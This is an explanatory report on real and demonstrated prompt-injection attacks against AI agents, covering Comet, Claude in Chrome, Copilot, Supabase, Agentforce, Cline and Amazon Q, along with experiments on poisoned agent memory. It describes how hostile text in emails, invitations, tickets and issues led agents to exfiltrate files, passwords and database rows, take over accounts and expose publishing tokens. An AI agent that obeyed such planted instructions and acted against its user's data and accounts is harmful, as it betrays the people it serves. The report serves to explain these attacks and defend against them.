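Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, contains an agent that can open pages, click and type for the user. On March 3, 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed another demonstration, which showed that outsiders could hijack this agent and use it to take files and passwords from the user's computer.

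Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test with two Google accounts, one for an attacker and one for a victim. The attacker's account sent an invitation to a job interview, with an injection far down in the description, where few people would look. When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the injection led the agent to a website with further instructions. The agent then searched the computer's folders, opened a file of made-up passwords, and sent the contents to an outside server by loading a web page. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning after the data had been sent, and in another, which ran in the background, it displayed no warning.

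Any browser can open files on the user's computer, but normally only when the user asks. An ordinary website can't make the browser read those files and send them away. Comet's agent had the browser's access to files and also took instructions from websites, so the separation between websites and local files no longer protected the user.

The researchers then used the same kind of invitation against 1Password, a program that keeps a person's passwords in an encrypted vault. People often leave the vault unlocked in their browser so that it can fill in logins. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the agent read stored passwords, then took over the 1Password account and locked its owner out. The agent didn't need to break the encryption because the owner had already unlocked the vault. This put every account whose password was in the vault at risk.

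TechIntelPro reports that 1Password attributes the flaw to Perplexity's agent. That seems right, but a vault that required the owner's fingerprint before revealing each password would still have reduced the damage. The Decoder reported that both companies had released fixes, but that users had to switch some of them on, which left users with the default settings exposed.

Zenity told Perplexity about the file theft on October 22, 2025. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and added code that stopped the agent from opening local files. On February 13, 2026, Zenity confirmed that the fix stopped the attack it had shown. But Zenity also got around the file block twice, because the block did not recognize every way of writing a file's address. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness in the checks they tested on rebuilt incidents. Running the agent in an environment that contains none of the user's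 files would be more dependable, since no code would then have to recognize a forbidden address.

The demonstration doesn't provide a success rate. The researchers could revise their invitation on their own accounts as often as they liked, and then needed only one attempt against a target. This limits the value of David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls. Perplexity might notice repeated failures in an attacker's account, but the victim's employer would see only the attempt that worked.

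### A mailbox as the key to other accounts

Zenity presented further demonstrations at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that they covered five browser agents: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge. The attack on Claude in Chrome began with a single email and a request to summarize the inbox. The agent then sent out the contents of the victim's Gmail, shared the victim's entire Google Drive, and took over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.

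The account takeovers relied on password resets. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent to their email address, so anyone who can read the mailbox can often get into those accounts too. A user who gives an agent access to email may therefore also give it access to accounts they never meant to connect.

The attack also worked in a mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity's overview does not name the model version or give a success rate. Its result is compatible with Claude Opus 5's perfect score in Anthropic's browser tests, because Zenity needed only one success for its demonstration.

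### ReLeak: Copilot again in December 2026

The closest successor to EchoLeak is *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which disclosed three more ways for an email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. It appeared on December 3, 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, a security company whose AI laboratory includes the team behind EchoLeak.

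As before, the email could sit unread until an ordinary request to Copilot retrieved it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways for data to leave: the address of an image, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment documented as blocking outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15. The researchers knew of no real attacks, so ReLeak also counts as a demonstration.

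Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits if customers agree. But between the two disclosures, other researchers also found a way to take data from Copilot. Their attack, SearchLeak, required one click and worked despite the extra safeguards in Copilot's search for large businesses. The Next Web argues that prompt injection makes old web flaws dangerous again. For example, a server that fetches any address it receives is a familiar problem, but it becomes more serious when a hijacked assistant can choose the address and put a company's documents in it.

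Microsoft's fixes have mostly blocked specific ways for data to leave. This is worthwhile because it stops data from leaving by those routes even if the model follows the instructions in a malicious email. But an assistant that can display images, save files and run code has many possible routes, and Microsoft must block all of them because an attacker needs only one.

Criminals have begun to target AI agents that process email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a real attack that the company Sublime Security saw on October 22, 2026. Emails to companies' financial controllers contained false invoices for about $88,000 and offered a discount that was about to expire. They also contained an injection, invisible to people, for any AI agent that processed the mail. The emails don't show whether any agent obeyed it.

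### Supabase: how one key defeated the per-row rules

Supabase hosts databases for websites and apps. One database may contain both support tickets written by customers and private records that no customer should see. To separate them, developers can use row-level security, a set of rules that the database applies to each row before returning or changing it.

Suppose a table contains 10,000 support tickets, three of them from a customer named Priya. A database rule might let logged-in customers read only the rows with their own customer number. If Priya's app requests every ticket, the database returns only her three. The database applies the rule to every request, so it still works if a programmer forgets to filter the results.

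The database decides which rules apply from the role attached to the connection. Pomerium, a company that makes access-control software, sets out the roles in a demonstration that the security firm General Analysis published in 2025:

| Who connects | Role | What the role can do |
|---|---|---|
| A customer using the public support form | `anon` | Create a ticket and add messages to it |
| A human support worker | `support` | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
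| A developer's AI coding assistant | `service_role` | Read and change everything, because the rules don't apply |

The last role is exempt because some trusted programs, such as one that makes nightly backups, need to read every row. A key for this role is safe only if outsiders can't influence what the program holding it does.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a developer who connects Cursor, a coding assistant, to a database using the `service_role` key. The connection runs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools. A customer has submitted a ticket containing an injection, and the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the agent then reads private data from the database and writes it into a text field that the attacker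 can see.

The rules had correctly limited the customer to writing a ticket. If a human support worker had followed the ticket's instructions, the rules would also have protected the private tables, because that worker's role can't open them. But the assistant sent its commands under a role exempt from the rules, and the database had no information about whose words had prompted them. As a result, the customer's text gained the highest level of access as soon as the assistant read it.

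Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, would not have helped, because the assistant wrote the database commands itself and they were valid. With a key for the `support` role, the assistant could still have listed the tickets but not read the private tables. A read-only key would have stopped it from writing the data into the ticket, but the data might have left through another of its tools.

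A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News, a discussion site, in July 2025 that the company was working on permissions that would let developers choose which services a model could reach and whether it could write to them. It was also adding warnings and injection detectors, which the engineer acknowledged were imperfect. The engineer complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages. The demonstration depended on a developer giving a powerful key to an agent that read strangers' messages, not on a programming mistake that Supabase could simply correct.

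### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that use the customer and sales records companies keep in its software. In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce with a severity score of 9.4. Noma had reported it to Salesforce on July 28, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news outlet. The flaw affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns form submissions on a public website into sales records.

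ForcedLeak, like the Supabase attack, was a demonstration in which the attacker only had to fill in a form. The injection stayed in the sales record until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then collected other customer data and placed it in the address of an image. Salesforce had a rule against loading images from unapproved sites, but the registration of a domain it trusted had expired. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses.

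Dataconomy (2025) repeats a description of ForcedLeak as the AI equivalent of cross-site scripting. It most resembles stored cross-site scripting, because the attacker writes something once and gains the rights of whoever opens it later. Output encoding doesn't help, since the agent has to read the form to do its job.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for the software's users, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs." Blocking untrusted URLs would not have prevented the leak at Supabase, because the data went into a support ticket on the company's own system, where the attacker read it.

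### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) named the pattern behind these cases in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on June 16, 2025, five days after the EchoLeak advisory. An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. In a later post on ForcedLeak, Willison called it a "classic" example of the trifecta.

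| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail and files the employee could open | Email | Image in the answer |
| Comet | Files on the computer | Calendar invitation | Loading a web page |
| ReLeak | Work email, chats and files | Email | Image, file link or code |
| Supabase | Every table in the database | Support ticket | Text field the customer could see |
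| ForcedLeak | Customer and sales records | Web form | Image in the answer |

All five are demonstrations. The rule is useful because a developer can apply it without estimating how often a model will obey an injection. Removing any one of the three elements prevents the theft, even if the model is fooled. An assistant that summarizes public web pages and has no private data has nothing to leak. One that searches a company's files but never reads anything from outside is also fairly safe, as long as those files contain no text from outsiders.

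Removing an element is hard. An email assistant needs private data and strangers' messages to be useful, so the element left to remove is the route by which data can leave. Most of the routes in the table were ordinary features for displaying an answer, opening a page or updating a record, rather than sending tools. People also create the combination themselves, for example by connecting a mailbox one week and a browser the next, because each connection looks reasonable alone.

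Software can apply the rule more selectively. It might let an agent send messages freely until the agent reads something from outside, then require the user's approval for every message for the rest of that session. An employee who uses the agent mainly to answer customers would get a request for each reply and might soon approve them all without looking.

The trifecta covers data theft but not other kinds of damage. The transfer from Grok's wallet involved no private data. Hostile text can be enough to make an agent delete files if it has the right to do so. The assistant at bunq had no obvious way to send anything to the attacker, but it could still mislead the customer.

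### Why the logs show a legitimate user

Suppose a company's log shows that Priya's account opened the salary file from her usual laptop at 9:14. Priya may have opened it herself, or her AI assistant may have opened it, either because she asked a question about salaries or because an email from a stranger contained an instruction to do so. The file server receives the same login and the same request in each case, so it records the same entry.

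Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* explains that web security has mostly assumed a person is behind the screen, so websites treat clicks and keystrokes in a logged-in browser as that person's. Claude's Chrome extension, which Anthropic released in test form in December 2025, stayed logged in at all times. An agent like this takes on the user's identity as well as their access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds that an attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the session is already open. Alarms for strange locations or repeated failed logins therefore don't go off.

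Data can also leave in ways that look just as normal. Comet sent its file by loading a web page, which browsers do all day. In EchoLeak, the final request could come from Microsoft's own servers. In the Supabase case, a log of database commands would presumably list them under `service_role`, so it might not identify the developer whose assistant ran them. Filters on incoming content don't help much either. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a company's web filter rates the email in the Claude demonstration as harmless because it is harmless to a human reader.

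This affects how much to trust reports that nobody exploited a flaw. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so once it knew how EchoLeak worked, it could look for requests that fit the pattern. Its statement that it found no evidence of exploitation therefore carries some weight. A research company's statement that it knows of no victims carries less, because it can't see other companies' records. Investigators don't know what to look for when a method hasn't been discovered yet.

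A company can keep better records by giving each agent its own identity, so that the log shows that Priya's assistant opened the file on her behalf. It can also store the user's request, the text the agent retrieved and every tool call together. An investigator could then see that a stranger's email entered the model's input just before the agent opened the salary file. That would be a reason to look further, though not proof that the email caused the action. The record would also contain copies of private messages, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the mailbox.

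### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies put on their websites to talk with potential customers. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce records using OAuth tokens, a common type of access token. In a real attack in August 2025, thieves obtained these tokens and used them to enter the companies' Salesforce accounts directly, without needing any hostile text.

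The Google Threat Intelligence Group dates the thefts from at least August 8 to August 18 and calls the attacker UNC6395. The attacker exported large amounts of data from one company after another. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities among the stolen data, and mentions deletions meant to avoid detection.

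A Google analyst told CyberScoop that Google was aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations," though a company whose token was exposed did not necessarily lose data. With the tokens, the attacker did not need each company's agent to read a hostile message and obey it, as hijacking the agents with injections would have required.

The tokens could also lead the thieves to systems that had no connection to Drift, much as a flaw in a web page led thieves to Heartland's card data. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of Salesforce customer orgs hit in clever attack* reports that the thieves were looking for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support cases.

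By late August the campaign had expanded to tokens for other services connected to Drift, including email. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google told customers to treat all these tokens as compromised. Google also advised them to cancel and replace the credentials and to check every connected system for signs of unauthorized access.

Narrower rights would have helped here in a way that better resistance to prompt injection could not. A chat agent that only records new sales enquiries has no need to read years of support cases, and a token limited to creating records would have been little use to a thief. If customers had restricted the tokens to Drift's own servers, Salesforce could also have refused requests from anywhere else. Narrower rights work equally well against a hijacked agent, but the server restriction would not stop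 one, because its requests would come from the permitted servers.

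## Software pipelines and cloud accounts: Cline and Amazon Q

The thieves who took Drift's tokens could enter the accounts of companies that had connected Drift. A token for publishing software can affect more people, because whoever holds it can send code to everyone who installs the product. In February 2026, someone used such a token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline, an AI coding agent, and the evidence suggests that a hijacked agent had exposed the token. In July 2025, an attacker used a different kind of token to add instructions for an AI agent to Amazon's coding assistant.

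### Build pipelines, publishing tokens and cloud credentials

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test a product's source code, package it and send the package to a registry, an online service from which users' computers download it. Many projects run these jobs, called workflows, on GitHub. The registry accepts a new version from anyone with a valid publishing token, so a thief with the token can release software that the product's developers have never seen.

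Coding agents often work on a developer's computer, where they can read files and run commands. Developers who manage cloud servers usually keep the credentials on the same computer. The agent can use these too, because it inherits the developer's privileges (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). Depending on the account, the credentials may let the agent copy a company's databases or delete its servers.

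A flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, exposed cloud credentials in 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories*, researchers at the security company Wiz found that attackers could steal them by getting a developer to open a malicious code repository. SC Media reports that the assistant ran commands from the repository without the user's consent. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, counters in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the user first had to agree to trust the project. Amazon fixed the flaw on May 12, 22 days after Wiz reported it. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack, because it didn't depend on fooling a model.

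### From a public issue to the right to publish

Cline is open-source and has versions for several code editors and for the command line. Its maintainers receive bug reports and requests as "issues", which anyone with a GitHub account can post. On December 21, 2025, they added a separate agent, running on Claude, to triage new issues by reading and answering them. The security researcher Adnan Khan soon found that this agent gave strangers a path to the publishing tokens. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explain how one right led to the next:

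1. Any GitHub user could give the triage agent text to read by opening an issue.
2. The agent could run commands on the temporary computer that GitHub provided for the job.
3. That job could write to a store of files that it shared with the project's other workflows.
4. A workflow that published a test version every night used files from the store and held the publishing tokens.
5. Those tokens could also publish the regular versions of Cline.

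The agent's formal permissions let it read the source code and edit issues, but not change the code. Anyone who reviewed only those permissions would have missed the shared store, much as a list of rights for Heartland's web page would not have included the card data.

The last step in the attack chain depended on how registries issue tokens. The two registries for Cline's editor extension tied each token to a publisher instead of a single product. The command-line version was on npm, a large registry for JavaScript software, which tied the token to one package, but Cline used that package for both nightly and regular releases. Khan recommended using separate packages and publisher accounts for the two, so that a token stolen from the nightly workflow could release only test versions.

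The triage agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which followed a strong injection 4.7 percent of the time in the single-attempt test described earlier. In Khan's trials on a copy of the repository, the agent followed the injection every time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Khan could choose the wording in advance and doesn't give the number of trials.

### A failed repair and an unauthorized release

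The dates in this table come from Cline, Khan and an investigation by Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan follows up three times and receives only a ticket number |
| January 28 | An unknown account posts a hostile issue |
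| January 31 to February 3 | The nightly workflow fails in unusual ways |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and begins replacing its tokens |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that stolen tokens still work |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all of them |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 on npm |
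| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as withdrawn seven minutes later |

On February 9 Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether an old token still works instead of relying on a dashboard.

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added command that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the same computer. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads. Automated systems also download packages, so this isn't a count of people. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but for about eight hours users could install it without a warning from Cline.

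OSV's official advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs also considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service, according to The Hacker News (2026). Bargury thought the severity was as high as possible. A low rating fits what the release did, but the token allowed the attacker to run any code they chose on every computer that installed the package, which justifies Bargury's rating. As with the Samy worm, the harm was mild because of what the attacker chose to do.

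### How firmly the evidence ties the flaw to the release

Cline confirms that the flaw could have given an attacker its publishing tokens, and that someone published version 2.3.0 using the token Cline had failed to cancel. The evidence that this person got the token through the triage agent is strong but circumstantial.

Bargury recovered the deleted hostile issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The account that posted it had a name resembling one of GitHub's own, and the text closely followed tests that Khan had run in a public copy of the repository. The attack came 12 days before Khan's article appeared, so the article can't have given the attacker the idea, though Khan's public tests may have. Cline had known about the flaw since January 1 and could have prevented the attack by switching off one workflow.

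Khan thought the nightly workflow's failures showed that someone had tampered with the shared store, but it was unclear whether the tampering had started with the triage agent. Khan says whoever published 2.3.0 had "presumably" exploited the same flaw. Bargury attributes with high confidence both the token theft and the release to the account behind the hostile issue. But that account and its attack files are gone, and its owner could have passed the token to someone else. In February The Hacker News still described the publisher and the motive as unknown.

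Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter rather than a criminal. The same account had targeted a test repository that another company had set up for people looking for flaws, and the Cline release installed harmless software. This is a reasonable guess, but Cline's users hadn't agreed to have that software installed.

### Amazon Q: instructions delivered in a software update

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the Amazon Q incident to a GitHub token with broader rights than it should have had. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's repository, and the pipeline automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

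The added code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent when a user started the extension, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the commands were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent would have used the user's own credentials to do this.

The Amazon Q incident was a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches users through the people or systems that make and deliver a product. The attacker already had the right to change the code and didn't need to hijack an agent to get it. The tampered product contained the prompt. At Cline, the attack apparently started with a prompt, and the tampered product contained an ordinary installation command.

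Training a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages doesn't defend against the Amazon Q attack, because code in the extension would have given Amazon Q its instructions directly, as if they had come from the user. CaMeL wouldn't help much either, because its planning model trusts the user's request. A model might still refuse an order to delete everything, but a cloud credential without the right to delete would be a more dependable safeguard.

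Amazon says the code did no harm because the attacker made a syntax error in writing it, which kept it from running properly. Amazon has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could check it more easily than most companies' statements about their own security, because everyone who had installed version 1.84.0 had a copy of the faulty code. The error was lucky for Amazon's customers, since Amazon's own release process had already sent them the code.

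### How one compromise reaches every user

A single hijack in a software pipeline can be enough to reach every victim, whereas the attacks on mailboxes and browsers needed at least one successful hijack for each. Cline's maintainers used the triage agent, but its rights gave attackers a route to the computers of people who had never used that agent or read the hostile issue.

Automatic updates can spread a tampered release quickly. Cline's had 4,000 downloads in eight hours, or about 500 an hour. If the rate was steady, withdrawing the release an hour after StepSecurity's alert would have limited downloads to about 600. Cline's editor extension was a much larger target, since the company had recently celebrated five million installs, and attackers could reach the extension's tokens through the same flaw until February 9. If 1 percent of those installations (a made-up figure for illustration)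 had updated to a tampered version before anyone noticed, 50,000 computers would have run it.

Being careful doesn't protect users much, because the update comes from the official registry under the developer's name. Khan advised Cline's users to turn off automatic updates until the company dealt with the risk. Users who waited a day before installing new versions, and skipped any that the maintainers had withdrawn, would have avoided version 2.3.0. But the same delay would leave them exposed for longer when an update fixes a serious flaw.

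Attacks on software distribution can cause enormous losses without any AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that a North Korean group used tampered software to steal $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, the largest single financial theft ever reported. That is more than 8,000 times the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet.

An attacker can also tamper with an AI agent in the same way as any other program. On October 29, 2026, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor found a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension store. Cursor's *Security notice* states that the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The copy tried to give the attacker lasting access to users' computers, but errors in its code and missing administrator rights would usually have prevented this. The attack didn't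 require prompt injection, and the notice doesn't mention it.

### What CrowdStrike's count of 90 organizations covers

The best-known count of similar attacks comes from the security company CrowdStrike. When it announced its 2026 report, the company said that attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools "at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts (CrowdStrike, 2026). Readers could take this to mean that attackers had hijacked agents in 90 separate cases.

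The full report gives a narrower account. In August 2025 an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to npm. The packages contained code designed to use AI tools already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code.

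The 90 organizations are therefore customers affected by one campaign. The figure doesn't show how many of their AI tools followed the instructions or how many organizations lost anything. It also leaves out victims who weren't CrowdStrike's customers, so the number running the code may have been much higher. As in the Amazon Q attack, a tampered package carried instructions for an agent with the user's rights. The campaign is poor evidence of how often text in an issue or an email hijacks an agent.

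### Read-only triage

In November 2026, Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, reported the same pattern at OpenAI, where an agent that labelled public issues offered a possible path to releases of its coding agent, Codex. They wrote that they had gained control over publishing the official package, which developers download millions of times a month. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious, noting that the researchers ran the critical steps in their own test environment, with looser restrictions than OpenAI's published settings, and did not release a tampered version. It remains uncertain whether the whole attack would have worked against OpenAI.

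OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a model that can't run commands. Cline removed its triage agent and plans to give any future one read-only access. In its post-mortem, Cline describes the earlier setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. If someone hijacks a read-only agent that only suggests labels, the likely result is a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct. But such an agent can't run a program to check whether a reported bug is real.

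This limit is becoming a default. According to Main Branch, a newsletter for developers, GitHub's system for running coding agents in workflows gives them read-only access unless the developer chooses otherwise, and isolates them from the rest of the pipeline.

Hostile issues can also affect workflows that contain no AI. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes research by the security company Radware, which found at least 83 malicious posts in 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes on September 1. The posts worked only if a workflow inserted a stranger's text directly into a command, and Radware found evidence of this in two cases. Developers can remove that flaw by passing the text to the command as a value, as a parameterised query does in a database. An AI triage agent has to interpret the text, so its developers have to limit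 what it can do afterwards.

### A barrier between triage and release

At Cline, the shared store connected a job that strangers could influence to one that held publishing tokens. Cline has stopped using the store in any workflow that handles these tokens. Khan had recommended this because a release matters more than saving a few minutes.

In June 2026 GitHub also changed the store itself. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a workflow can no longer write to the main shared store if someone without permission to change the repository can trigger it. The rule protects projects even if their maintainers have never heard of the problem, much as safer defaults in common tools protected projects from SQL injection.

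### Short-lived tokens

The token used against Cline still worked eight days after the company tried to cancel it, and perhaps three weeks after someone stole it. Trusted publishing instead gives a workflow a credential that expires soon after the release, so one stolen weeks earlier would no longer have worked. Cline now publishes to npm only this way, and each version carries a signed record of the code and workflow that produced it.

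The Hacker News quotes Plate's advice to disable publishing through traditional tokens as well as enabling the new system. Until recently, some projects had a reason to keep those tokens. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) explains that maintainers needed a long-lived token to change which version users receive by default. GitHub removed that need on September 30.

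An attacker who controls the release workflow while it is running can use even a short-lived credential before it expires. Short-lived credentials also depend on the registry trusting the right repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes how an outsider could take over an abandoned repository name that npm still trusted. GitHub now cancels trust links between npm and a repository after 48 hours if nobody has validated them.

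### Approval at the registry

Cline told Khan that its regular release workflow already required a maintainer's approval. That didn't stop version 2.3.0, because the stolen token could be used to publish directly to npm, outside the workflow. Similarly, the assistant's Supabase key bypassed the database's rules.

The registry can enforce the approval instead. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that can submit a new version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. If Cline had used such a token, its maintainers would have received a request to approve a release that none of them had started.

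These tokens are optional. They still allow other changes, such as marking versions as outdated, so GitHub advises developers to protect them like any other token that can change a package. In January 2027, npm plans to stop the older tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly. Approval will still work only if maintainers read what they approve, and a busy maintainer could have overlooked the single command added to Cline's package.

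## Experiments on poisoned agent memory

A user may not know that their agent has stored a false memory, and so may not remove it. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note tells an agent to name a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The agent still completes the task, so the user has little reason to look closely.

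Memory poisoning works only if the agent stores the hostile text, retrieves it later and acts on it. In 2026 several research teams measured these steps separately. Their results range from no effect to success in about three-quarters of tests, and much of the difference comes from how each agent writes and reads its memory.

### How agent memory works

The software around a language model supplies its memory in four steps:

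1. Write: the model or a separate program selects something worth keeping from a session, such as the user's preferred airline.
2. Store: the software saves it in a file or database, as the original text, a summary or a list of facts.
3. Retrieve: when a new task begins, the software looks for entries that seem relevant, or simply loads all of them.
4. Use: the model receives these entries together with the user's request and may act on them.

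Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, express this cycle in two equations:

- M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)
- c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

Here t is the session number, and each session contains one task. M_t is the memory after session t. τ_t is the full record of that session, including the user's request, the agent's actions, the tools' outputs and the agent's final answer. U is the memory system's update method, which combines the old memory with the new record. In the second equation, x_t is the user's request in session t, ρ is the retrieval method, and c_t is the text from memory that the model receives along with the request.

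Suppose the agent reads a hostile email in session 1. The email is part of τ_1, so the update may copy some of it into M_1. When session 2 begins, the system searches M_1, and c_2 may include the hostile text even if the agent reads nothing from outside in that session. If a rule requires the user's approval only after the agent has read outside content in the current session, the remembered text would not trigger it unless the software recorded where each memory came from.

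Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call such an attack cross-session stored prompt injection, by analogy with stored cross-site scripting. Under their definition, a memory, a file in the agent's workspace or a record in a connected application can carry the attack, as long as it survives the first session, enters the model's input in a later one and changes what the agent does there.

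The researchers tested the idea in 486 cases with simulated shopping, travel and finance agents. In each case, the agent first received a hostile request. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation but kept the stored data, and opened a new session with an innocent request. On average, the five models stored the hostile content in 77.4 percent of cases. The later session loaded it in 86.3 percent of those cases, and the loaded content changed the outcome 64.6 percent of the time. Overall, 41.9 percent of the attacks succeeded at all three stages.

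A low success rate at one step of an attack doesn't make an agent safe. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the hostile content in 37.0 percent of cases but acted on it every time a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B stored it in 96.3 percent of cases but acted on it 39.6 percent of the time when a later session loaded it. The whole attack succeeded about equally often on both models, at 34.6 percent on GLM-5.1 and 28.4 percent on Llama. The attacker's aim mattered more than the choice between these two models. Across all the tests, attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5 percent, and attempts to change its preferences 6.8 percent.

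### One hostile text, many later tasks

MemoryDojo tracks the effect of a single hostile text over a series of tasks. It contains 155 runs of 3 to 60 tasks each, adapted from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues used to test CaMeL. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In each run, the researchers added one hostile passage to something a tool returned, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. The attacker's goals were small and easy to check, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

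The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five open-source memory systems. The table shows the results for 93 runs, each with tasks from a single field, such as banking.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Share of those tasks in which the agent acted on it | Share of all later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
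| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

For A-MEM, the share of later tasks affected is the chance of retrieval times the chance that the agent acts on what it retrieves:

0.898 × 0.234 = 0.210

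The 93 runs contained 709 tasks after the first session. A-MEM retrieved the hostile text in 637 of them, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 149.

When the model received the hostile passage, it obeyed at about the same rate with four of the five memory systems. The systems differed mainly in how often they gave the model the passage. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and this step seems to have dropped the passage in many runs. Graphiti stored the passage almost every time, but its search returns short statements about how people and things are related, and these often left the passage out. In one banking run, the database held the exact text, but the search results didn't include it.

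With A-MEM, the agent also followed the hostile text in about a quarter of the sessions where it first read it, or roughly 23 hijacks across the 93 runs. The immediate effect per task was slightly stronger than the later one, but there were many more later tasks, so memory raised the number of hijacks from about 23 to more than 170. In the formula for expected loss, persistence increases the number of exposures.

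When the researchers refined the text for each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to 44.0 percent for A-MEM and 46.3 percent for Letta, so the earlier figures are not an upper limit. Letta retrieved the refined text only a little more often, but the agent followed it in 64 percent of the tasks where it appeared, up from 24 percent.

### Persistence and propagation

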